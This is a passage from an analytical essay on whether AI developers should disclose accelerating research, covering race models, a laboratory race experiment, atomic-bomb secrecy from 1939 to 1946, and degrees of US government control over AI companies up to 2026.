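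The same point explains why information hurts in the 2013 model. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability can't tell where the cliff is, so it expects each cut in safety to raise its chance of winning gradually. With public information, both teams know exactly where the cliff is. If the real contest has no cliff, the information reveals much less.

One commenter on the post argued that such cliffs mostly don't exist, since nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a lot. That seems right for selling AI products, but less clearly so for automating AI research, where an early lead might compound until nobody could catch up. Another commenter objected that the usual pressure comes from companies getting more money and staff in each round for whatever they have just built. Such a race could be unsafe even without a cliff at the end.

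### When openness calms a race

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, incorporates this objection into a new model. It keeps the 2013 model's capabilities, safety levels and enmity but limits the race to two teams and lets luck affect who wins. A "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a higher score helps. When m is 0, each team has an even chance, and when m is infinite, the higher score always wins, which reproduces the 2013 model. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 55% of races when m is 2, 62% when m is 5 and 73% when m is 10.

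Luck makes close races much less dangerous. For two teams that know they are exactly equal, the equations give a safety level of 2 / (m × e), capped at 1, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 1, the teams keep full safety when m is 2, but only 0.4 when m is 5 and 0.2 when m is 10. In the 2013 model, equal teams with public information keep no safety.

Publicly announcing capabilities could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the announcement reveals. If the teams learn that they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader has more room to be careful, and the follower has less to gain from recklessness. Solving the model's equations for an enmity of 1 and an m of 5 gives a 60% risk of disaster if the capabilities are equal, about 47% if they are 0.5 apart, and about 24% if they are 0.9 apart.

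With private information, a team never learns that its rival is out of the running, so the calming effect can't happen. Emery and colleagues simulated races with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6, the value at which a score lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and safer when m was lower. When m was close to 0, no team cut corners under any condition.

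The extra danger from openness may also be small where it exists. If m is infinite, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% at these settings, whether information is private or public. The no-information condition was at least as safe as the others for every value of m, but it is the condition a developer can't choose.

Emery and colleagues say a race is likely to be decisive if everyone knows how to build powerful AI, for example by training existing algorithms with more computing power. Teams would then reduce the risk by hiding their performance. If many paths are possible and researchers don't know which will work, luck matters more and openness is safer. Automating AI research could make a race more or less decisive. A small lead in automation may grow by itself, but a company with thousands of automated researchers still has to find ideas that nobody has had yet, and it can't be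 sure of finding them first.

Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count too, each team bears a smaller share of the risk from its own carelessness, as with carbon emissions, and so takes fewer precautions. In the no-information case with maximum enmity, if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, teams choose half the safety level they would if only the winner's counted. With µ at 1 and an infinite m, that raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. This matters for quiet acceleration because the companies trailing the leader will also have powerful models, and their shortcuts could do harm too.

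In their plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (the lead author had by then changed his surname) say that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. They note that the top AI labs invested significantly in safety even though they regularly published capability results, which the 2013 model does not predict. This is weak evidence, since the labs might have spent more on safety if they had known less about each other. They also caution against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

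The figures above come from a preliminary draft. The peer-reviewed version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), presents the contestants as states racing for a dangerous military technology and still finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects.

### What people did in a laboratory race

These models assume that companies calculate their best response correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* instead tested how people behave in a race for small amounts of real money. The researchers recruited 471 people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round.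 If both players chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

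The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict people's choices in the race, and it didn't. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe development 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups.

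In the main analysis, the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development was the opponent's choice in the previous round. In one version, the odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. When the researchers let the effects of the two players' past choices and positions depend on each other, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for players who had themselves just played safe. In a different statistical model, of the kind the researchers had registered in advance, the comparable figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

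The effect in the title is weaker. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and stopped being so when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The simplest analysis also found no sign that players who were behind took more risks. So the experiment gives better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that falling behind makes them reckless. All these findings about positions and responses were exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading them as causal effects.

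The more serious limit for the question of silence is that both players always saw each other's progress, earnings, last choice and accumulated risk. The researchers varied the size of the setback risk but never hid anything, so the experiment can't show whether a player who knew less would have raced less. It also can't separate the effect of learning that an opponent is going faster from the effect of learning that they are cutting corners, because an unsafe move revealed both. A developer that announced a large multiplier would be reporting only its speed, and could report its safety work as well.

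The researchers also built a simple evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only equilibrium strategy was to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. Players can't do this without seeing each other's moves, so in a very dangerous race secrecy might remove a strategy that keeps both players safe. However, the model fitted the players' behaviour best when the researchers assumed a lot of random noise, so it describes real choices only loosely.

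### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg, an economist at MIT, and Andrew Koh, of Columbia, models why it is hard to arrange a pause among competing AI developers. The paper reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

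In one model, two companies develop a technology at the same steady pace. Each continues until it chooses to stop, and it can't start again. A company earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk depends on the more advanced company's technology, so it continues if only one company stops and disappears once both have stopped. When the risk is high enough, each company would like to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop alone.

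If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology. At some level, the risk is so high that a company wouldn't benefit from continuing even if its rival had stopped. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so both stop at or before that level without a treaty. They still go at least as far as a company with no competitor would.

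Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. During the delay, the company that stopped loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to the disaster. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is not worthwhile, and both companies may race until the disaster happens. In one of their numerical examples, the disaster arrives after one unit of time on average if nobody stops. Endless racing can persist only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average, which is so long that the companies have practically no information about each other's stopping. Under a further condition on profits and risks, fast enough detection guarantees that both companies eventually stop, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

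Even with fast detection, both companies may go too far, because each prefers to wait for the other to stop first. The problem gets worse if a company suspects that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh describe two ways companies could still coordinate. One company could stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows, or both could stop at an agreed time.

Faster detection makes it easier to stop first, since the rival will follow sooner. But it also makes breaking an agreed stop more tempting, because a company can briefly keep going, check whether its rival has stopped, and then stop without losing much. Faster detection can therefore be worse than slower detection if it is still not fast enough.

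In their example, each company thinks there is only a 1 in 12 chance that the other is willing to stop. With an average delay of 3 units of time, an agreed stop can work. With a delay of 1 unit it can't, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If the delay falls below about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so racing to certain disaster is no longer an equilibrium. If the companies trusted each other more, they could avoid most of this. With a delay of 2 units, endless racing stops being an equilibrium once each company thinks the chance that the other is willing to stop is above about 17%. These numbers depend on made-up profits and risks, so the pattern is more useful than the values.

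Both companies in the model advance at the same pace, so each knows exactly how advanced its rival is as long as the rival keeps going. A company can only fail to see that the other has stopped. This bears indirectly on race avoidance, because a developer that has kept its research speed secret for years also makes it hard for anyone to notice when it slows down. Rivals who can't see the slowdown have no reason to slow down too. A company that wants the option of stopping first would need a way to make the stop visible quickly, for example through an outside evaluator who knows how its computing power is being used.

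*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about firms that break an agreed slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh show that, even without an agreement, two companies that would both prefer a slowdown can fail to slow down because neither can see whether the other has stopped.

### What the models leave out

All three models fix the information conditions at the start, so no company decides whether to publish. Emery and colleagues list this as a gap and note that publications and demonstrations bring real companies prestige and attention, which help them raise money, but also help their competitors. They would also like to study companies that reveal part of what they know or try to find out about each other. A company that could choose would probably publish when it is far ahead, to make rivals give up, and stay quiet when they are close behind. Rivals would then learn something about its position from its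 silence, so that information would no longer be fully private.

The only audience in these models is the other racers. A racer cannot inform a regulator but not a competitor, and no government, investor or voter responds to the news. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about selective disclosure, and the models leave out the possibility that officials who learn of an acceleration would restrain the whole industry.

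The information in these studies is also always true. In the public condition, each team knows the others' real capabilities, and in *Racing to Ruin* a signal that a rival has stopped is never false. A real company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid attention. If rivals discount such announcements, an honest company's claim of a wide lead may not reassure them, but it could still persuade a worried competitor to spend more.

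None of the three models covers a partial leak, in which a developer's figures reach one foreign rival through espionage but stay hidden from the others. That rival would be in the public condition and the rest in the private one. Emery and colleagues say, though, that espionage could make secrets impossible to keep, in which case the public condition would apply even if the developer wanted secrecy.

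The models also leave out some of the harm of disclosure. Learning that an advance exists helps rivals choose what to work on, but in the models, learning about a rival can affect how much risk a team takes but not how capable it is.

Finally, the race models deal with a team's level of capability, while news of acceleration is about how fast it is progressing. Suppose two companies have equally good AI models today, but one has a progress multiplier of 4 and the other 1.5. If they compared only their current AI models, they would think they were level, which Emery and colleagues' model treats as the dangerous case. If they compared multipliers, they would see that a gap was about to open, but none of the race models covers how the slower company would respond.

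## Who was kept in the dark about the atomic bomb

The race models fix in advance what each team knows, but in 1939 physicists had to decide for themselves what to share. A few tried to stop their colleagues from publishing results that might help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. During the war, the American bomb project hid its purpose from most of Congress. American and Soviet archives have since opened, so historians can compare what each audience knew with what the people keeping the secret thought it knew.

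### Szilard's campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up causes others to break up. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists had little enthusiasm for the idea because they thought his chain reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science.

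In January 1939 Szilard learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. If fission released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen.

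On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if it did. He added that he might send a cable later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about his uranium research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

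The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask their journal to delay their papers. After the French report, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also thought silence would put pressure on Joliot, since the Americans could read the French results without sharing their own.

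On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, so that they could later prove who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. This selective disclosure was meant to exclude the dictatorships, and it came close to working. Two prominent British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along too, though he doubted that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts.

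Joliot refused, and Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in openness between scientists. His team doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power. The team also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Finally, they had read an American press release that wrongly credited the Washington laboratory with their discovery, and concluded that the secret was already out. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more believable.

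On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The article convinced many physicists. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their own authorities. Official research programmes followed in both countries, and the article may have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences. The Columbia physicists gave up on secrecy and published their results.

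Joliot's refusal ended a plan that almost everyone else had accepted. Weart says the effort "failed disastrously", but the harm is hard to measure. The same article started the British research that later helped persuade President Roosevelt to pursue a bomb, while Germany never came close to building one. Silence might not have held for long anyway. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out, but did not publish, that a nuclear reactor could sustain itself with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down.

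### The censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly kept publishing. When Szilard asked a government committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good moderator. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep the result secret. German physicists measured carbon's absorption later that year and wrongly concluded that it was too high. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

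In May Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making it, without seeing its connection to a bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had just become chairman of a small committee on uranium publications, and he asked journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Authors would eventually get credit, with the original date of their work. The editors agreed, and within weeks American fission research had disappeared from the journals.

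The idea of a fission bomb was already in the popular press, so the physicists could no longer hide it. Breit's committee could still hide details that would help a rival choose which route to try. The carbon result was one such detail, and the secret stayed valuable only because the Germans got their own measurement wrong.

Other clues had already appeared in print. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, to help calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls wrote in his memoir that he had wondered whether to publish it, the historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Soviet researchers also learned of American and German progress from a 1940 *New York Times* article, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

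### A gap in the journals

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by neutrons. By 1942 he was serving in the armed forces, and the German invasion had stopped most Soviet nuclear research. He noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics, and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own.

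The letter may have had little effect. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Peierls, who reviewed Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, doubted that the letter would have been enough by itself. Moscow had already heard from its spies, who in autumn 1941 confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb and delivered the MAUD report, in which British government scientists explained that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap and did nothing. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived about German work.

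Scientists had already used open publications to try to interest the Soviet government in atomic weapons. In February 1941, V. A. Maslov argued for them in a *Letter to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relying largely on research published abroad. The Radium Institute (1941), a Soviet research body that reviewed his proposals, called the practical use of nuclear energy "a more or less distant prospect". Soviet scientists could learn from foreign papers that a bomb might be possible, but officials paid more attention to evidence that another government was spending money on one.

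Flerov knew the field well enough to notice that the papers had suddenly stopped, and he correctly inferred that the Americans had a project. But he reached this conclusion almost two years after Breit's censorship began, and about six months after the spies had reported.

### What Congress and Moscow knew

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had about 120,000 workers by early 1945. Its managers could hardly hide that something large was going on, so they concentrated on hiding its purpose. On 25 February 1945 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, described the difficulty to his superior, Henry Stimson, in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. He explained that the money had come from funds for Army engineering and for "Expediting Production". Officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" in closed sessions, and Stimson had spoken to the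 Speaker of the House and other leaders. One committee knew that the project had cost $1.2 billion, but officials declined to answer several of its members' further questions.

Members of Congress were growing impatient with rumours of waste. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the site at Pasco, in Washington State. Albert Engel, a congressman on the military spending subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". He also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion" to visit the main sites.

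Patterson's stated reason for all this was to protect the secret. Kokotajlo, in his essay for the AI Futures Project, writes that leaders of the Manhattan Project also feared Congress would cut off its money. The complaints about waste make that plausible, but Patterson didn't give it as a reason. If Kokotajlo is right, military secrecy was partly a pretext for avoiding oversight.

Project officials also overestimated how well they were hiding the work from foreign spies. According to Steven Aftergood's *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014), their 1944 internal history claimed that prompt action had kept spies from passing on any substantial information. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. He also told them that plutonium atoms split spontaneously often enough to rule out simpler designs. The first Soviet bomb,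 tested in August 1949, closely copied the American one. Soviet agents had also reported the expected date of the first American test, though they were off by a few days.

As a senator, Truman dropped his committee's investigation of the Manhattan Project at Stimson's request, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. As vice president he still didn't know what the project was for. Stimson told him after Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima. By then, Stalin had received briefings on the bomb and signed orders expanding the Soviet project.

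Secrecy worked better against Germany, the enemy the physicists had feared in 1939. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, was in British custody when he heard about Hiroshima on the radio, and at first he didn't believe it. But the Allies knew little about the German project either. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) describes how they feared a German bomb until a mission in 1944 found that the Germans had made little progress. For much of the war, the Americans were racing a competitor that had, in effect, decided not to build a bomb.

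### Knowing about a bomb and seeing one

The Soviet response to Hiroshima is the best evidence here for the race-avoidance argument, because Stalin reacted much more strongly to a public demonstration that the bomb worked than to secret reports that it was feasible. He had known about the American work for years, but his own project remained small. In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, its leaders asked for only about 400 more people. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a top priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way.

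The end of the war partly explains this, because the country could finally spare people and materials. But the May request came after the German surrender and was still modest. Knowing that the bomb would work also had some technical value. Peierls noted that Soviet scientists had this advantage, though they also had Fuchs's description and a published American report to guide them.

When Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, he mentioned only a new weapon of unusual destructive force, although a group of his own advisers had recommended telling Stalin about the bomb and the need to discuss its control after the war. Stalin already knew about the bomb. Holloway believes that Stalin would have wanted one whatever Truman said, but that telling him openly might have left less distrust. Holloway concedes that Stalin could also have taken this as a threat.

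### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Within a year of Hiroshima, the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave control of nuclear technology to a new Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The Commission became the owner of every plant that could make enough fissionable material, such as plutonium, for a bomb, and of all such material in the country, including any that private researchers might produce later. It had to compensate the previous owners. The Act also cancelled patents that were useful only for producing this material or for making atomic weapons, again with compensation.

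The rules on information were just as broad. "Restricted data" covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Even a scientist who made a discovery without government help might not be free to publish it. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. The government could not exchange information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The ban included Britain, which had sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site.

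The law did require the Commission to support independent research, and it let others own small reactors that couldn't make enough material for a weapon. The Act also required that Congress be kept "currently informed", because the War Department had not told most members about the bomb during the war.

### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

American physicists accepted censorship in 1940 because they thought war was close. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Competing AI developers have no common enemy to make them accept censorship. An American developer that stays quiet to avoid a race is hiding its work from American competitors as well as from China.

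The field was also small. Nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, so Szilard's group could reach anyone likely to publish on fission neutrons. AI research has no such gatekeeper, and even in 1939 a single team in Paris was enough to defeat the plan.

The Manhattan Project was a government program with the president's support. The War Department could turn away a Senate committee, call on the FBI and pay for everything without asking investors. A private developer has none of this authority, and it might also be hiding from the executive branch, which kept the atomic secret. The project's success in avoiding Congress is therefore weak evidence about whether a company could avoid the White House.

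Finally, the atomic bomb was not a commercial product, so Turner could withhold his plutonium paper without disappointing customers. AI developers sell models that reveal some of their progress, and they need investors who want to hear about the rest. The closest parallel in 1939 is Joliot's team, which published its discoveries and worried that losing credit for them would make nuclear power harder to fund.

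## Fear of state takeover as a reason for silence

Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress had made the production of nuclear material a government monopoly. A developer whose AI systems greatly speed up its research may fear the same treatment, and may keep quiet to avoid giving officials a reason to act. The intervention it fears could range from regular reporting to the government, which would let the company carry on much as before, to nationalization, which would end it as a private business.

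In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) considers an outright seizure of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind unlikely in most democracies. He expects governments to gain control gradually, through equity stakes, subsidies, export controls, national-security vetoes and companies' dependence on public contracts. He thinks that, by this standard, the nationalization of AI has already begun.

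### Degrees of state control

The table lists six degrees of control, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the American legal power behind each.

| Degree of control | What the government gains | Main US legal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Information about models, tests or accidents | State laws, and the Defense Production Act's power to collect information | Congress has passed no general reporting law for AI developers |
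| Imposed security and clearances | A say in who may use a model or work on it | Conditions in classified contracts, and export controls | The conditions bind only companies that want the contracts, and export controls mainly restrict foreigners |
| Compulsory contracts | First call on a company's products | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | The Act may not cover a product that the company doesn't already make |
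| Equity stakes | A share of the profits and sometimes votes | Deals in return for public money | The government has no general power to demand shares |
| Forced pooling of computing power | Control over how companies use their chips and data centres | The Defense Production Act's power to allocate resources | The president may first have to show a serious shortage |
| Nationalization | Ownership of the company and direction of its research | A new act of Congress | The president can't seize an industry alone, and the owners have a right to compensation |

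The order is only approximate. A government with a non-voting 5% stake in a company has less influence than one that can make the company serve the army first. Reporting duties alone give officials no control, but they help officials decide where to use stronger powers.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies fill national defence orders before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities. TBPN Digest (2026) calls this "control without equity", because the government gets priority without owning any of the company. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers report on their largest training runs and their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

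The Commerce Department's rules under the Defense Production Act let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item, unless the department directs otherwise. An order for an existing AI model is therefore easier to defend than an order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain tasks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that what the Act permits depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides.

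Pooling several companies' computing power would be a new use of the Defense Production Act. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. A president could try to make that case for AI chips.

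The government can require background checks and secure buildings from companies that want classified contracts, but a company can avoid these rules by turning the contracts down. Export controls are harder to avoid. They can stop foreign nationals from using a technology even inside the United States, which matters to AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign.

Procurement law gives the government a way to punish a company without commanding it. The defense secretary can label a supplier a "supply-chain risk" and exclude it from contracts for sensitive military systems. The company loses business, and other contractors may stop using it too, but the government doesn't get the company's technology.

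The best-known limit on outright seizure comes from the Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Court ruled 6–3 that the president could not do this without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. The Defense Production Act did allow the government to requisition property in 1952, but Truman had not used its procedures, and Congress let that power lapse the following year.

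The ruling restrains a president who acts alone, but Congress could still nationalize AI companies if it paid the owners. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is only a partial precedent, because the government already owned the main nuclear plants. A president could also try to stretch an existing law to cover AI, and a company might give in before a court ruled, because a long lawsuit and lost contracts could cost it more than obeying.

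### The argument for hiding acceleration from the state

The case for silence rests on four premises:

1. Officials would take control if they saw the acceleration.
2. They do not already see it.
3. Their control would be worse for the company, or for the world, than the company's own.
4. Silence would delay their control long enough to matter.

An official who learned that a company's research was running several times faster than before might conclude that the company would soon have abilities the government lacked, and that ordinary legislation would come too late. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, made the plainest statement of this kind in a June 2026 post, arguing that labs which talk about recursive self-improvement and race ahead are inviting nationalization. Because he was warning companies about both what they said and what they did, a company could respond by talking less or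 by slowing down. Sacks also doesn't make the government's decisions. The Hindustan Times lists him as an outside participant in the White House AI task force that Trump set up in October.

The third premise has two versions. A company might think that government control would harm the world, for example because one president would then command the most powerful AI systems. Or it might want to keep its profits and independence. Both are reasons to stay silent, so a company could use the first as a pretext for the second.

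### Would government control be worse?

Some people who expect the government to step in think it should. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could protect AGI from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence needed a government chain of command. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, on terms like those of defence contractors. If he was right, a company that hid its acceleration would delay the government protection it needed.

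In March 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, Futurism reports. He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current path. Casey Newton, a host of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, thought Altman did not want the government to nationalize AI companies, at least not yet.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take AI companies away from their owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. When some readers took this as a call for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) replied three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense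 Production Act. But the Act gives the government priority and allocation powers, not ownership, so Congress would have to pass a new law. The owners would probably still have to be paid, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. In his view, officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and competition and free speech would suffer. He would rather address concerns about AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

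Kalash is less opposed to public ownership but worries about conflicts of interest. A government that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or hold it liable for harm. He recommends that a separate public fund hold any shares, with few or no voting rights, and that the government get no special power over model outputs.

These disagreements depend partly on which danger someone considers worst. A single national project might end the race between American companies, which would help if that race is the main danger. But it could also intensify the race with China and leave fewer independent people able to object to the project. Thierer argues against government control in public, where others can answer him. If a company hides its progress because it shares his view, the public has to debate the question without the relevant facts.

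### Disputes over use

The events of 2026 test the premise that officials would act if they saw acceleration. The government acted against AI companies, or threatened to, several times that year, and most of the triggers are clear.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei of Anthropic and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using the company's AI. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to get its software anyway. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that the two threats conflict, because the first treats the company as a danger to the military while the second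 treats its technology as essential.

The Pentagon went ahead and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that Hegseth's first announcement was so broad that carrying it out would have destroyed the company. The official notice was much narrower, though Mowshowitz considers it illegal too. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

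This dispute was about the terms on which the military could use models that Anthropic already sold, so hiding a research speed-up would not have prevented it. A stronger secret model might even have made the Pentagon more insistent once officials heard of it.

Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, gave a more general warning at around the same time. He said that if Silicon Valley expects to take everyone's white-collar jobs and also turns the military away, nationalization will follow. Elon Musk replied that this was a "good point", according to Futurism. Sacks's warning, by contrast, was about recursive self-improvement. To follow Karp's advice, a company would need to work with the Pentagon and reassure workers, whether or not it talked about its research.

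### Released models and incidents

The government took its most forceful action of the year on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, though it later restored them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

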